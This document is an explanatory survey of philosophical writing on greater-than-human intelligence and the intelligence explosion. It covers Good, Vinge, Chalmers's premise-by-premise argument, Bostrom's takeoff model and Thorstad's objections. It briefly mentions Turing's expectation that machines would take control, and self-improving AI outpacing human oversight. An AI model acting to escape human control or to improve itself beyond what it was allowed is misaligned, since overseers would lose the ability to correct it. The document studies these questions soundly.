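# Models of greater-than-human intelligence and the intelligence explosion in philosophical writing

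## What "more intelligent than any human" means

Greater-than-human intelligence is the ability, so far hypothetical, to outdo every human at intellectual work. Philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in connection with the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. In this scenario, a machine that can design better machines might set off a rapid rise in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent successor. The rise would end in *superintelligence*, intelligence far beyond that of the most capable human. Not all of these writers expect an explosion. Some expect people themselves to become more than human, and some doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

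### From Good to Chalmers

Most writers start from a definition by the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often cut this condition when they quote the passage.

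Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. It covers only machines that far surpass humans at every intellectual activity, but the cycle of machines designing better machines requires superiority only at machine design. A system that was better than every engineer at building AI but mediocre at poetry would not meet the definition, yet it could still start the explosion.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) traces parts of the idea back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann came close to Good's mechanism. He held that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can build only automata simpler than itself, but that automata above that level can build others more complex than themselves, and that this process can become "explosive". In 1951 Alan Turing expected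 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

The word "singularity" also goes back to von Neumann, though only at second hand. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains; theoretical models put one at the centre of a black hole. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958), a fellow mathematician and friend, recalls a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The only evidence is this one-sentence paraphrase, which is undated and does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

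Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made that connection. Vinge first used the term on a panel in 1982, then in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the *Omni* passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a turning point as impossible to see into as the middle of a black hole, and the world will move "far beyond our understanding". Vinge was worried partly as a writer, because an author could no longer set an intelligible story more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

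Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has four years left. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

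Academic philosophers came to the subject late. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2010) observed that Good's article had gone largely unappreciated and that the discussion had taken place on internet forums and in popular books. He recast the idea as an argument with explicit premises, so that opponents could see what they had to deny. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the replies in two special issues. In *Introduction*, their editor, Awret (2012), counted more than twenty replies.

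### Three uses of "singularity"

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for at least three theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, distinguished them in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and stated a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil defends the thesis of *accelerating change*, which he describes as a law of accelerating returns. On this view, people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little because technological advances speed up later ones. In the strong version, technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when human-level AI will arrive.

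The *event horizon* view is Vinge's. Human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and on this view, minds more intelligent than any human would make the future different in kind. According to the strong version, nobody can predict that future, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

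Good's *intelligence explosion*, which Yudkowsky also defends, rests on feedback. If technology can improve intelligence, the improved intelligence can improve the technology. In the strong version, this works like a nuclear chain reaction, where each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 1.1, the chain keeps growing until it meets physical limits, whereas at 0.9 it dies out after about ten improvements in total.

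Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips, to 2099 and past the arrival of machines smarter than people. This assumes, contrary to Vinge, that prediction still works after that point and, contrary to Good, that smarter designers would not change the rate of doubling.

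Chalmers uses "singularity" only for Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. The *singularity hypothesis* is the claim that an intelligence explosion will occur and break the continuity of human history. In a 2009 essay for the website Edge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario in which a "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, each cycle runs faster than the last, and radical superintelligence follows within weeks or hours. Bostrom also allowed for a more gradual transition.

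### Levels and kinds of superhuman mind

How far beyond the human does a mind have to be? Chalmers marks three levels:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers uses "AI" in a much narrower sense than the everyday one, which covers any chatbot. The argument for an explosion goes through these steps in order. The mouse is only a rough comparison, since nobody has measured the distance, and Awret uses an ant instead when restating the argument.

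For this scheme, Chalmers assumes a measure that assigns a value of intelligence to any system, and he later asks how the argument would go without one. The measure depends only on behaviour, so a system can qualify whether or not it is conscious. He also stipulates that running faster does not by itself make a mind more intelligent.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classifies such minds by how they surpass us. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted on organism.earth, is an emulation (a working software copy of a brain) that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The figures are consistent, since five hours at that speed are equivalent to nearly six years at the original's.

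A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of anything existing today. Companies and academic fields are already collective intelligences, but they fall well short of this standard. A research field with millions of copied digital scientists might meet it. Such a system does best on work that divides into parts. It gains less on a task like finding one fact online, where ten times as many people would finish only a little sooner, but one person working ten times as fast would finish in a tenth of the time.

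Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* uses the book's definition of a *quality superintelligence* as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual illustration is the gap between people and other animals. Vinge made the same distinction in 1993 between "weak" superhumanity, which is fast thinking, and "strong" superhumanity. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever reach a human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog.

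Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. He and Chalmers classify some systems differently. Bostrom counts a copy of an average person's brain running at ten thousand times normal speed as a superintelligence, while Chalmers, who doesn't consider speed, counts it only as AI.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

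"Explosion" suggests a particular kind of growth, but writers are often careless about which kind they mean. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so the amount added keeps rising. In hyperbolic growth the percentage also rises, fast enough that the curve would reach infinity at a finite date.

Chalmers takes an example of hyperbolic growth from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which Yudkowsky later marked as obsolete. In the example, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are AI systems that start at human speed. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run on the faster chips and do two years of work in one, so the second doubling takes a year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The *generation time*, the time from one AI system to its improved successor,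 halves with each doubling of speed. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … equals 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After *t* years, the speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times its starting value.

The table sets this curve beside a linear and an exponential one. All three start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
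| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.36 | 8.00 |
| 3.75 | 2.88 | 3.67 | 16.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.00 | no finite value |

After one year, the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three. Anyone with slightly noisy data from the first two years would struggle to tell which curve the data followed.

The curves are easier to tell apart by percentage growth than by the amount gained. The linear curve gains 0.5 every year, which is 50% in the first year but 20% in the fourth. The exponential curve gains 41% every year, so its yearly gain grows from 0.41 to 1.17. The hyperbolic curve gains 33%, then 50%, then 100%. "Progress is getting faster" is therefore true of both the exponential and hyperbolic curves when growth is measured in amounts, but only of the hyperbolic curve when it is measured in percentages.

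The ambiguity affects some well-known growth figures. Bostrom writes, in a passage from organism.earth, that early humans needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity for another million people to live at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and the modern world economy achieves it every ninety minutes. The time needed to add a fixed amount would also shrink under steady exponential growth, so these figures do not by themselves show that the percentage growth rate has risen.

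No physical process reaches infinity, and Chalmers grants that finite energy alone would stop this one. The date at which a hyperbolic curve diverges is best read as the date by which the model must have failed. Speed and intelligence might still climb to the physical limits, and Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near those. Generation time also doesn't have to halve on schedule. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts the shortest delays in software, where each cycle of the feedback loop means training a new model, and the longest in chip production, where it means building a factory.

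### AI in late 2026, and four open questions

In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Bostrom distinguished narrow skill from general intelligence: bats beat people at sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic, but the deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to replace humans across the board. As of December 2026, AI systems are far more general than a calculator but still uneven. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. Yet in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything, does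 not exist yet. Whether today's systems count as AI or AI+ in Chalmers's sense depends on whether, and how, such uneven abilities can be combined into an overall measure.

Views divide on four questions. The first is whether intelligence can be measured on one scale, as talk of "levels" assumes, or whether minds differ in too many ways to be ranked. The second is whether *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does some or all of the work of building better AI, produces faster and faster gains or whether each gain takes more work than the last. The third is how much a more intelligent mind could achieve, since some problems may be unsolvable at any level of intelligence. The fourth is whether humans could understand such minds if they came to exist, or whether Vinge was right that their thinking would be beyond us.

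## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's reasoning takes up one paragraph, and a reader who rejects the conclusion may find it hard to say which step is wrong. Chalmers split it into premises, so that a doubter has to choose one:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, on the same condition.

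Chalmers argues from three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be human-level AI, which he simply calls "AI", before long. The extension premise is that improved versions will surpass the most intelligent human soon after. The amplification premise is that their lead will become enormous soon after that. Together the premises imply that superintelligence is coming, unless a "defeater" prevents it. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, which is more cautious than Good or Vinge. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI appeared within thirty years, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

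A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems, including people, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a ban and lack of interest. Inability does not count as a defeater, because if it did, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial.

### Could machines equal human intelligence?

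Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with two arguments. The emulation argument is that the brain, like every other organ, is a machine in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and people will in time be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A simulation that behaves like an intelligent person is human-level AI. The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster.

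In his 2012 reply to a symposium of 26 articles on his paper, Chalmers reduced the argument from evolution to a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out a selection effect. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens, so human existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Intelligence that evolved separately from ours, as in octopuses, is better evidence because this effect doesn't apply to it. Chalmers therefore relied mainly on the emulation argument. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating neurons and their connections, another century for any structure still missing, and a third century for a body and an environment, though he admitted that these were rough estimates.

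There are several well-known objections that no computer could do what a brain does. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas based one on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas argued that a human can see that the statement is true but a machine built on the system cannot, so no machine can equal a mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reached a similar conclusion and attributed the difference to quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, denied that human thinking consists of applying explicit rules to symbols.

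Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but his argument does not depend on that, because it does not require AI to be a conventional computer. If Penrose is right, engineers could build devices that exploit the same quantum processes. If Dreyfus is right, the brain may still run on processes below the level of symbols, as neural networks do, and engineers can build those too. This reply works for the equivalence premise but makes a later step harder to defend. The argument requires AI to be improved "soon after" it reaches human level, and a machine that depended on poorly understood quantum effects might be much harder to copy and improve than software.

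In 2012 the philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to challenge the argument for an intelligence explosion. He claimed that a machine limited to what Turing machines can compute can never create one that computes more, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence differs from computational class. A mouse, an ape and Einstein may all fall within the Turing-computable class, and nobody has shown that Einstein is near the highest intelligence possible within it.

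John Searle objects that a computer running a program need not understand anything. In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols, without understanding what the answers mean. Ned Block likewise argues that a system could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Chalmers can set both objections aside because his measure of intelligence depends only on behaviour. That choice is fair, since a machine better than any engineer at designing machines could start an intelligence explosion whether or not it understood what it was doing.

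That leaves a strong form of dualism, in which the brain is steered by something nonphysical that nobody can reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version. Other commentators in 2012 feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers can add these if intelligence needs them, for instance by putting the system in a robot among other intelligent systems. They could also simulate a brain and its physical and cultural surroundings, though that might take more resources than simulating the brain alone.

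Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so behavioural experiments bear on the equivalence premise. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a three-party Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine for five minutes and then has to pick out the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same prompt, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from how often they picked the real person. Two baseline systems did far worse. Judges picked GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

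Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected that no such study had followed Turing's instructions precisely. They ran the game with GPT-4 and no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the person. Since GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, the longer conversation may not fully explain the result. By contrast, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a newer experiment in Finland with 36 games, in which 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three judges could not decide. The researchers had predicted that the Finnish language and culture would give the model away. Because the sample is small, 17 out of 33 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

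These results support the equivalence premise only for conversation, because a judge who cannot tell a model from a stranger has not tested whether the model can run a research project. The results also weaken the strong form of Dreyfus's position, that no computational machine could emulate human cognitive activity, because these neural networks run on ordinary digital chips. No success at conversation could refute Lucas's argument, which concerns what a formal system can do in principle.

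### From human level to beyond it

The extension premise depends on how people get to human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, AI+ should follow soon afterwards. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, is not extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

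Brain emulation is not an extendible method either, because beyond a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. This is a problem for Chalmers, since emulation became his main support for the equivalence premise in 2012 but is among the weakest routes for the extension premise. He supposes that emulated brains, which could run on faster hardware or in large groups, would help find an extendible method. This is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument.

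The awkwardness now matters less in practice. The systems that pass for human in conversation came from machine learning, which Chalmers listed among the extendible methods, and their developers have repeatedly improved them by changing the learning algorithm or extending the training. Developers trained these language models without a complete understanding of human psychology, which counts against Igor Aleksander's 2012 argument that designing a mind more intelligent than our own would require complete self-knowledge.

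Someone who still rejects the extension premise has to hold that people are at or near a limit, either because no mind can be more intelligent or because people can create minds as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the maximum.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers turns Good's paragraph into a proof by induction to get from AI+ to superintelligence. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If a machine exceeds its creator by at least δ, it can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ. The series AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and so on therefore continues, and with enough steps reaches any level of intelligence. To ensure that the steps add up to a large increase, Chalmers suggests treating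 δ as a ratio and setting superintelligence at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

The argument depends on whether each machine can create that successor. Chalmers supports this step with the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If machines 10% more intelligent can design successors another 10% more intelligent, and so on, intelligence passes 100 times its starting value in the 49th generation. If only half of each gain carries over, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

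The table adds three further patterns. All five start with a gain of 10%.

| Gains in successive generations | Multiple after 10 generations | Generations needed for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, … (each a tenth larger than the last) | 4.4 | 20 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 | 49 |
| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … (each a tenth smaller than the last) | 1.9 | never; levels off at 2.65 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.3 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
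| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … (each half the last) | 1.2 | never; levels off at 1.21 |

Small departures from the thesis can prevent an intelligence explosion. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before, that fraction must be about 98% or more for intelligence ever to rise a hundredfold. In the row that divides 10% by the generation number, intelligence has no upper limit, but a hundredfold rise would take longer than the universe has existed. An opponent therefore needs to argue only that gains shrink from one generation to the next, not that intelligence has a ceiling. However, the thesis doesn't have to hold forever, since Chalmers restricts it to some suitable class of machines and to as many generations as superintelligence requires.

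The answer also depends on the scale. Suppose that successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some test, a gain of 100% each time. If we measure intelligence by the logarithms of those scores, the same machines gain 15%, then 13%, then 12%, and the thesis fails. Chalmers therefore requires a measure that roughly matches our intuitions about intelligence. But people may not have intuitions about whether one mind is 10% more intelligent than another.

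To support the thesis, Chalmers compares Turing with an average human. He says the difference in their design ability is small, but that it is the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. He expects a 10% gain in ability to bring breakthroughs and a next gain of more than 10%. The Turing example shows that small differences in ability can make large differences in output, but not that the output includes a still better designer. Nobody knows, either, by what percentage Turing's ability exceeded the average.

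Chalmers regretted that none of his commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thinks the argument may depend largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that ever smaller increases can converge to a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require every step to be at least δ. This is correct, but the definitions cannot guarantee that such a step is possible, so McDermott's objection can be restated as a doubt about the thesis itself.

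A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody of the argument. Suppose that we train a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that the limits of the human brain would impose diminishing returns anyway. A machine designer can at least replace the machine that learns, whereas a teacher has to work with the brains that pupils have. The parody is still useful because it has the same form as Good's paragraph and is clearly too weak to establish its conclusion, which shows that the argument for an intelligence explosion needs support from facts about AI design.

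### The argument without "intelligence"

Chalmers restates the argument for people who deny that intelligence is a single property, using two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that we can create systems with more *G* than we have, and that a system with more *G* is at least proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. *H* is some capacity we care about that increases with *G*. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* a particular kind of reasoning.

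The formal version gives every system *x* a positive number *G*(*x*), and uses *G′*(*x*) for the highest value of *G* that *x* can build into another system. *G* is self-amplifying if two conditions hold:

- *G′*(us) > *G*(us).
- For any systems *a* and *b* in the line that starts with us, if *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), then *G′*(*a*)/*G′*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

Suppose people score 100 at programming and the best system they can build scores 110. That system is 1.1 times as good as its makers, so by the second condition it can build one that scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. The next can build one that scores at least 133.1, and the *n*th system scores at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ.

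*H* can follow *G* much more loosely. The argument only requires that for each level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in *H* takes a thousandfold rise in *G*, the process needs 73 generations instead of 49. A machine with high *G* does not need to have high *H* itself, as long as it can create systems that do. For example, better designers are not obviously happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

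### What could stop it

The restatement shows where the argument could fail. Chalmers sorts the possibilities into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

*Structural obstacles* would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself for long enough. People might already be near the limit of possible intelligence, they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or successive gains might shrink. Chalmers considers shrinking gains the most serious of these obstacles. Designers who proceed by small improvements might also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the design worse. Chalmers replies that a mind can change in a great many directions, and that an intelligent designer can also jump to a very different design that looks promising.

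With *correlation obstacles*, a capacity explodes without much improvement in the capacities we care about. For example, programming ability might increase enormously while the ability to solve scientific or social problems barely improved. Chalmers regards the strength of these correlations as an open question. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026, published as *Import AI 477*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described AI as beginning to operate at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. He believes that the early stages of the singularity have begun. In Chalmers's terms, Clark's description is mainly evidence about *H*, here the ability to do science. An explosion also requires AI systems to get better at making better AI systems.

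*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters, which can be situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, or motivational. People may not want to build such machines or may forbid them, and AI+ systems may decide that creating successors is against their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely of all. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not stop the work, because a foreign power might then get there first. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and that they urged governments to act.

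### The speed explosion

The argument so far does not imply that the process would be fast. If every generation took two years, 49 generations would take 98 years. Chalmers bases his "soon after" on a separate assumption, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

Speed could also explode by itself. In Yudkowsky's series, in which endless doublings of speed fit into four years, the designers become faster but need never become more intelligent. Chalmers also combines the two explosions, with designers who become 10% more intelligent and twice as fast in each generation. After 20 generations they would be less than seven times as intelligent as at the start, and the 29 generations still needed for a hundredfold rise would have to fit into the last two minutes of the four years. No one could build and test a machine at that pace, so the combination is best taken as an illustration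 of how much the outcome depends on *generation time*.

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) is different from the four-year series. It has two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on AI, scaled so that *R* = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Adding researchers makes the price of computing fall faster, which lets the same budget buy more artificial researchers. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years.

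For any positive *R*, *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Solving the equations exactly makes each figure about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff also estimated costs for the model, guessing that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. After forty years of repeated halving, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars, and a budget of ten million dollars a year would reach the infinity point about eleven years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold in those years. In his view, the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting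 cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies. In his equations the machines become cheaper and more numerous, but no single machine has to think faster than a person, so "population explosion", a term Chalmers uses in a footnote, describes the model better than "intelligence explosion".

Speed and numbers matter even to someone who rejects the proportionality thesis. Chalmers asks McDermott to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being might not be superintelligent by Chalmers's definition, but he thinks the gap between it and us would be at least as large as the gap between a human and a dog.

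### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

Chalmers counts generations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the rise as continuous and asks how fast it would go:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the design effort applied to improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom says the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms, and he gives no units for them.

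The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project that builds it, and the rest of the world. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. Past that point, any gain in the system's ability adds to the effort that improves it. He uses "takeoff" for the passage from human level to a level far above all of humanity combined. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries.

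Bostrom works through two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is constant and all the effort comes from the system, so intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its current level, which is exponential growth. In the other, people apply constant effort before the crossover and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capacity. He assumes that this relationship continues after the crossover, when the system adds its own effort. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and the two after that take 4.7 and 2.7 months. Capacity has grown a thousandfold 17.9 months after the crossover and would be infinite at 18. Growth in this model is hyperbolic, as in Yudkowsky's series. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds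 growth of this kind harder to achieve than recent models based on economics suggest.

Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. A system might lack a single insight and improve suddenly once it was found. More computers could run more copies of the system. A machine that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. Only a system that reached human level before reading much could improve this way, and today's language models are trained on large amounts of text first. Bostrom also thought the first such system might need an expensive supercomputer, which its owners could not cheaply scale up. For this reason among others, he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

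In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) used the same equation to reach the opposite result. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty of improving a more intelligent system cancels out the extra effort it contributes, and growth becomes linear. This could happen if a system makes the easy discoveries first. Bostrom argues that a fast takeoff could still occur if recalcitrance rose moderately and effort grew quickly enough, although Benthall writes that Bostrom does not mention rising recalcitrance. They disagree about how steeply recalcitrance rises, and neither has a measurement of it.

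Benthall examines prediction, a skill that any intelligent system needs. A system that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better prior beliefs, or gathering better data. Accuracy has a maximum, hardware limits speed, and the only intelligent way to choose better priors is to learn from data. Large improvements must therefore come from new hardware and new data, and a program cannot get either by rewriting itself. This weakens the case for Bostrom's fastest scenarios, in which a sealed-off program improves within hours. The argument applies less to a system that can order chips and run experiments, and it does not establish how far present systems are from the limits on accuracy and speed.

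## The objection that progress would slow down

Benthall's argument concerns only prediction. A broader objection is that almost every kind of improvement gets harder as it goes on, so self-improving AI would slow down well before it reached superintelligence. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, develops this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow fast enough for long enough, and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not overcome them.

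### What Thorstad grants and what he disputes

For the sake of argument, Thorstad accepts that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may come close to the human level. He also doesn't think the vagueness of the word "intelligence" helps the sceptic much. In an October 2025 podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he credits Chalmers with showing that if machines scored far beyond the human range on a set of a hundred reasoning tests, it would reassure nobody to hear that the tests did not measure intelligence.

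He disputes the claim about growth. He uses a definition from a 2012 anthology, in which a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Most advocates have in mind machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth.

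Thorstad insists that this growth would have to be sustained. A reader of Kruus's *Summary* of the paper objected that a few days of explosive growth might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would resemble the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The number of doublings matters more than the number of days, since a thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings whether it happens over a week or a century.

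Thorstad also uses population as an example of hyperbolic growth that did not continue. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued hyperbolic growth would make the population infinite by 2026. That year is nearly over, and the world has a little more than eight billion people. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The forecast of hyperbolic growth was wrong largely because people began to have fewer children. The feedback loop in AI research doesn't depend on birth rates, so it would have to break at a different point. Still, a hyperbolic curve that has fitted decades of data can stop fitting as soon as one link in the loop changes.

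### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims, by which he means claims that are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. Advocates of the singularity hypothesis therefore need more than a proof that explosive growth is physically possible, or a few considerations that point towards it. In the abstract of the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published abstract he calls them "undersupported", which fits this approach better. Yet he also says in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, which is a much stronger claim than that its advocates have not made their case.

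Whether the claim is extraordinary depends on the comparison. Another reader of Kruus's summary pointed to estimates that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, in which case further acceleration would only continue an old pattern. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI made a similar point in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024). Thorstad replied that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, and that history contains shifts from slower to faster growth but no period of accelerating growth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that this sounds very much like growth that has accelerated over time. Greenblatt seems right about that, but shifts spread over thousands of years are weak evidence that another could happen within months.

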